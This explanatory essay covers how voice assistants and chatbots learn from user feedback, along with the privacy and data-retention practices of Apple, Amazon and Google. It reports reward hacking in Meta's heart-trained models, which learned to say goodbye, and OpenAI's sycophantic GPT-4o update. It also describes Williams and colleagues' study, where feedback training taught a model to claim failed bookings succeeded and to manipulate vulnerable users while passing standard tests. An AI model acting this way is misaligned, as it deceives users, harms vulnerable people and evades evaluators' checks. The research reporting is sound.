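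P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, measured the cost at Apple:

| Version | ε | Users required | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, no noise | No guarantee | – | 19.1% |
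| Federated, less noise | 7.2 | About 70 million | 20.4% |
| Federated, more noise | 4.5 | About 7 million | 23.7% |

Training on a central server gave 17.8%. The user numbers are extrapolations, since the researchers simulated only 34,753 users and assumed that accuracy would stay the same with millions. At the size they tested, there was practically no privacy guarantee. The simulated users also had correct transcripts, which real users rarely provide.

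Pelikan and colleagues consider an ε below 10 useful in practice. But with an ε of 7.2, adding one person's data could make some result about 1,300 times as likely (e^7.2). This is a worst case, and the real effect is probably much smaller, but an ε of 7.2 still falls far short of guaranteeing that nobody can learn anything about an individual.

Noise also hides the kind of information that user corrections are supposed to provide. If the system conceals whether one person said an unusual name, it will have trouble learning that name until many people say it.

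### What Apple collects

For some features, Apple polls phones instead of training on them. In 2025 it explained how it finds out which prompts are popular in Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji. Apple queries phones whose users share analytics to check whether they have encountered a particular phrase, and some of the phones send a random response.

A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose 10,000 phones each answer truthfully half the time and otherwise say "yes" or "no" at random. If 10% have encountered the phrase, about 30% will say "yes": 5% from truthful answers and 25% from random ones. Apple can subtract the 25% and double the remainder to recover the 10%, without knowing whether any particular "yes" was true. With 10,000 phones the margin of error is about 2 points, but with 100 it is about 18. Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before its system can detect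 it.

For longer text, Apple generates artificial emails and has each phone check which ones most resemble its user's own. Apple learns which artificial emails match most often across all phones and uses them to create training and test data, without collecting anyone's emails.

Apple gives ordinary Siri requests less protection. According to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026), Apple by default keeps transcripts along with the type of request and whether it succeeded, and may use them for up to two years to improve its products. It stores them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. Each identifier would usually last long enough to connect a failed request with the user's rephrasing of it, but not to show whether someone was still using Siri the next month.

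People who opt in share more data with Apple. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, lists audio, Siri's responses and the links users open from some searches as additional data. Apple may keep this data for up to two years, or longer for the small share that its staff review.

In 2025, Apple said it didn't train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI features, on user interactions. That changed with iOS 27 in September 2026. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that Apple collects the same kinds of data as before from people who opt in, but now also uses it to train those models. Apple (2026) says it neither stores nor has access to users' personal data when Siri requests go to its Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple can therefore answer a request without keeping it, but it still wants some users'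 recordings for training.

### Does removing annotators protect privacy?

Amazon's researchers present learning without annotators as a privacy gain, and it addresses the main complaint of 2019, that strangers were listening. But it doesn't change what the device records, what the company receives or how long the company keeps it. Amazon has separate settings for storage and human review.

Automation can give a company a reason to collect more recordings. When people label the data, the company has little reason to keep far more recordings than they can get through. Google says machine annotations are easier to produce, so its models can learn from more audio. Automation also doesn't necessarily replace human reviewers. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Legal*, the company stores transcripts and recordings of voice interactions by default and uses both software and trained reviewers to process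 them.

Some newer products delete the audio but keep what they derive from it. On Alexa's website, Amazon transcribes spoken requests in the cloud, deletes the audio and treats the text like a typed request. Amazon's Bee, a small device worn or attached to a phone, does something similar with whole conversations. Amazon (2026) says Bee processes audio in real time, then deletes it, but the device produces summaries, to-do lists and "memories". Customers can connect these to Alexa+ or use them for shopping recommendations. TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* reports that Bee's transcripts remain until the user deletes them, though Amazon says only customers can access them.

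Deleting audio removes a person's voice, which can reveal their age or accent, but leaves their words, which may be more sensitive in a conversation about someone's health or money. It also removes the best way to check a transcript. If Bee transcribes a friend's remark incorrectly and saves the wrong words as a memory, nobody can play the recording to find out what the friend said.

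## What changes when the assistant is a large language model?

By late 2026, Amazon, Google and Apple were replacing their older assistants with ones in which a large language model interprets requests and writes the replies. User feedback corrected a single component or wording in the older assistants, but in the new ones it can change the tone and length of replies on every topic, and how readily the assistant agrees with people.

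### The new assistants and their training policies

Amazon released Alexa+ to a limited group in 2025, then widened access in stages. It opened to everyone in Canada in June 2026 (Quintet, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*, 2026). Amazon made it free to all American Fire TV users in August (Rao, *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*, 2026). By October, all Prime members could use it at no extra cost (Hively, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, 2026). An early version reached Japan on 29 October (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*, 2026).

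Google began removing Google Assistant from Android phones on 4 September 2026 and moving people to Gemini. Simons reports in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (2026) that the option to switch back was disappearing from the Gemini app by the end of September. Google had planned the change for 2025, according to Li's *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (2026).

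Apple released its rebuilt Siri on 14 September 2026. That January, Google (2026) and Apple had jointly announced that Apple's next foundation models would build on Gemini. Apple describes a family of five models, of which two run on the user's device and three run on Private Cloud Compute. One of those three is for requests that involve complex reasoning or the use of other software.

Some of the three companies have said more than others about training on conversations. Storyboard18's *Apple assures Siri users their data stays private* (2026) reports that Google by default uses people's conversations with Gemini to improve it, but that Apple won't share Siri conversations with Google.

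| Assistant | What is documented | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Amazon told Alexa customers that it used recordings to improve its services | Whether people's reactions train the language model behind Alexa+ |
| Gemini | Google uses conversations to improve its models by default, according to Storyboard18 | How much ratings count, and for what |
| Siri | Apple trains its foundation models on text and audio from people who opt in | Whether a repeated or rephrased request counts against a reply |

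While the new Siri was in beta, Apple still ruled out training its foundation models on user interactions. Miller reports that the setup screen in the finished version asks people to "help improve foundation models and Siri" and offers two choices, "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". The screen has no option to share text alone. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) concludes that Apple needs customer data to make the new Siri work well. This is plausible, but it is the outlet's inference.

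None of these statements shows that all three companies now train their assistants on thumbs-up ratings, as some chatbot makers do. The detailed evidence about such training comes from chatbots, mainly Meta AI and ChatGPT.

### How one reaction can affect every reply

When Alexa learned to replace "stickable me" with "Despicable Me", the change affected only that wording. A chatbot's developers instead use feedback to train a reward model, then train the language model to get high scores from it. The loop works roughly like this:

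1. Users react to replies, for example with a thumbs-up or a heart.
2. Engineers train the reward model to predict the reaction from the conversation and the reply.
3. The language model writes several replies to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.
5. The company tests and releases the new model, and users react to that one.

Amazon's survey-trained model worked on the same principle as step 2, but Amazon used its predictions to find defects, whereas here the predictions determine how the assistant writes.

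A small preference can spread quickly. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies open by praising the user's question, and the reward model scores those slightly higher. For each prompt, the model writes four replies and learns to imitate the best one. The chance that at least one of the four opens with praise is:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

If the model imitates the winners perfectly, 34% of its replies will open with praise after one round and 81% (1 − 0.66⁴) after a second. The subject of the prompt makes no difference, so a habit that people liked in conversations about their poetry will also appear in answers about tax. In practice, other differences between the four replies also affect the scores. Developers also usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which slows the process.

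### What Meta learned from hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can press on a reply to add a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to predict hearts from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although people rarely add one even to a good answer.

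Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of replies a person hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who enjoy a chatbot probably both add hearts and come back. Even if hearts did cause people to return, raising the share of replies with hearts from 0.1% to 0.128%, the largest gain Meta achieved, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

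The team then trained three versions of Llama, Meta's language model. All three had a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators. The versions differed in how much weight they gave to hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | Hearts ignored | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
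| Helpfulness score | – | 4% lower | 16% lower |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version that increased hearts by 28% lost 16% on helpfulness and also got worse on safety, although the paper's introduction describes an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". For the smaller gain of 9.7%, the researchers assigned users at random but calculated the margin of error as if each prompt were independent. Prompts from the same person probably aren't, so the result, which only just reached significance (p = 0.034), might not be significant if the calculation accounted for this.

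People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the trained models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model, and when one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

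Replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

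The reward model worked much better as a test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real people used that version, so Meta could use it to stop an update that people would like less. But the team had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. A model trained on the score may score high only because it has learned to say goodbye.

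### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model it was using in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing answers over sound ones. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

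OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks what ChatGPT thinks of their weak business plan, and the model could reply frankly or flatter them:

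| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reward from thumbs | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Total, main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total, 60% main reward and 40% thumbs | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The main reward still favours the frank reply by the same amount, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

It is less clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy, but calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no results for a version without the thumbs ratings. The training on thumbs ratings and the model's sycophancy are both documented, but the causal link between them is a well-informed inference by OpenAI.

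OpenAI also failed to catch the problem in testing. Standard evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so the same kind of feedback helped to train the model and to approve it, much as Alexa's feedback interpreter did. No test measured sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

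OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible but hard to turn into a reward. In Apple's study, a single unhelpful response had only a small, short-lived effect on whether people returned. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are.

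### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined how harmful such training could make a model. They used other language models to simulate the users and supply the feedback, because repeatedly testing a harmful model on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They started with a small version of Llama that its developers had already trained to behave safely, then retrained it over several rounds on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

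| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

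In these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users better judgement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Behaviour like this is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations will include two vulnerable users on average, and has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

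The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up 75% of it in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

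The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen with real people. The researchers designed the feedback to reward harm, and they describe the setup for risky choices as unrealistic. Still, the result requires only a small minority of users to give this kind of feedback, which is plausible.

They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share, whereas a user's own conversation can reveal a lot about that user. This complicates the case for personalisation, because the history that helps an assistant choose the right "Fearless" could also show which listeners respond well to flattery. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

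### Labels from the next message

Because hearts and thumbs are rare, researchers have also looked for feedback in users' next messages. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) creates labels from how the user responds, including whether they reply, how long the reply is and whether it sounds positive.

Different signals can reward opposite behaviour. Hearts favoured responses that ended a conversation, whereas a label based on whether the user replies counts the last response in every conversation as poor. A model could raise its score on that label by ending each response with a question. Such an engagement reward might suit a chatbot that people use for company, but not an assistant that mostly sets timers.

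*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a more flexible method, in which a language model rereads its own past conversations and classifies each follow-up as positive, neutral or negative feedback. The model is instructed to treat words such as "no" and "undo" as signs of a negative reaction, and to lean towards negative if the message sounds neutral. Unlike Amazon's feedback interpreter, the method needs no annotators. But the instructions also treat moving on to the next stage as positive. That makes sense when a task has fixed stages, but the same rule would wrongly count it as positive when the Alexa users gave up on Imagine Dragons and asked for pop music.

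Training on users' follow-up messages has had mixed results so far. After getting uneven results, Liu, Zhang and Choi came to see users' complaints as more useful for understanding what people want than for training.

### What users notice and annotators don't

The main argument for training on user feedback is that annotators may want something different from the people who use the product. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, who can't anticipate everyone's goals. Apple's published results for its new models illustrate the gap. Its in-house graders preferred the new main server model's replies on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 version's on 8.7%. This is good evidence of improvement by Apple's standards, but it doesn't show whether Siri's users got what they asked for, since the graders weren't the ones who needed the answers.

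The GPT-4o case supports both sides. Users' ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic, but OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after release, when it recognised the problem. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

This suggests treating complaints and approval differently. Engineers can investigate a complaint and reject it if the reply was right. A model trained to win approval will learn whatever earns it most easily, including flattery and well-timed goodbyes. Negative feedback isn't automatically safe to train on either. In the booking experiment, simulated users punished the model for admitting that a booking had failed, and it learned to hide the failure.

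As a partial remedy, Han and colleagues propose counting the predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward only at the end of a conversation. They leave this for future work. In practice, they tried several weights and found that a low one limited the damage.

### When the outcome can be checked

Assistants have an advantage over general chatbots, because many of their tasks leave a record. A booking service returns either a confirmation or an error, and a smart light reports whether it is on. Engineers could compare that record with the assistant's reply instead of relying on the user, who may not know what happened. The booking experiment shows where this would help:

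| What happened | What the assistant says | Likely feedback | Does the record expose a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking failed | "The booking failed" | Negative | No, the reply was honest |
| Booking failed | "You're booked" | Positive | Yes |
| Booking failed | "Are you sure you want to go?" | Possibly positive | Only if the check looks for unreported errors |
| Booked for the wrong date | "You're booked" | Positive at first | No |

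The last row shows the old problem with completion rules, which is that a confirmation doesn't prove the booking was the right one. A useful check would therefore combine the record with later behaviour, such as a cancellation. There appear to be no published results from 2026 on training Alexa+, Gemini or Siri this way.

Many conversations with assistants built on large language models leave no record of whether the assistant succeeded. When Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions from users, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In such conversations, a company has little besides the user's reaction to judge a reply by, and the users who enjoy a reply most may be the ones it serves worst.
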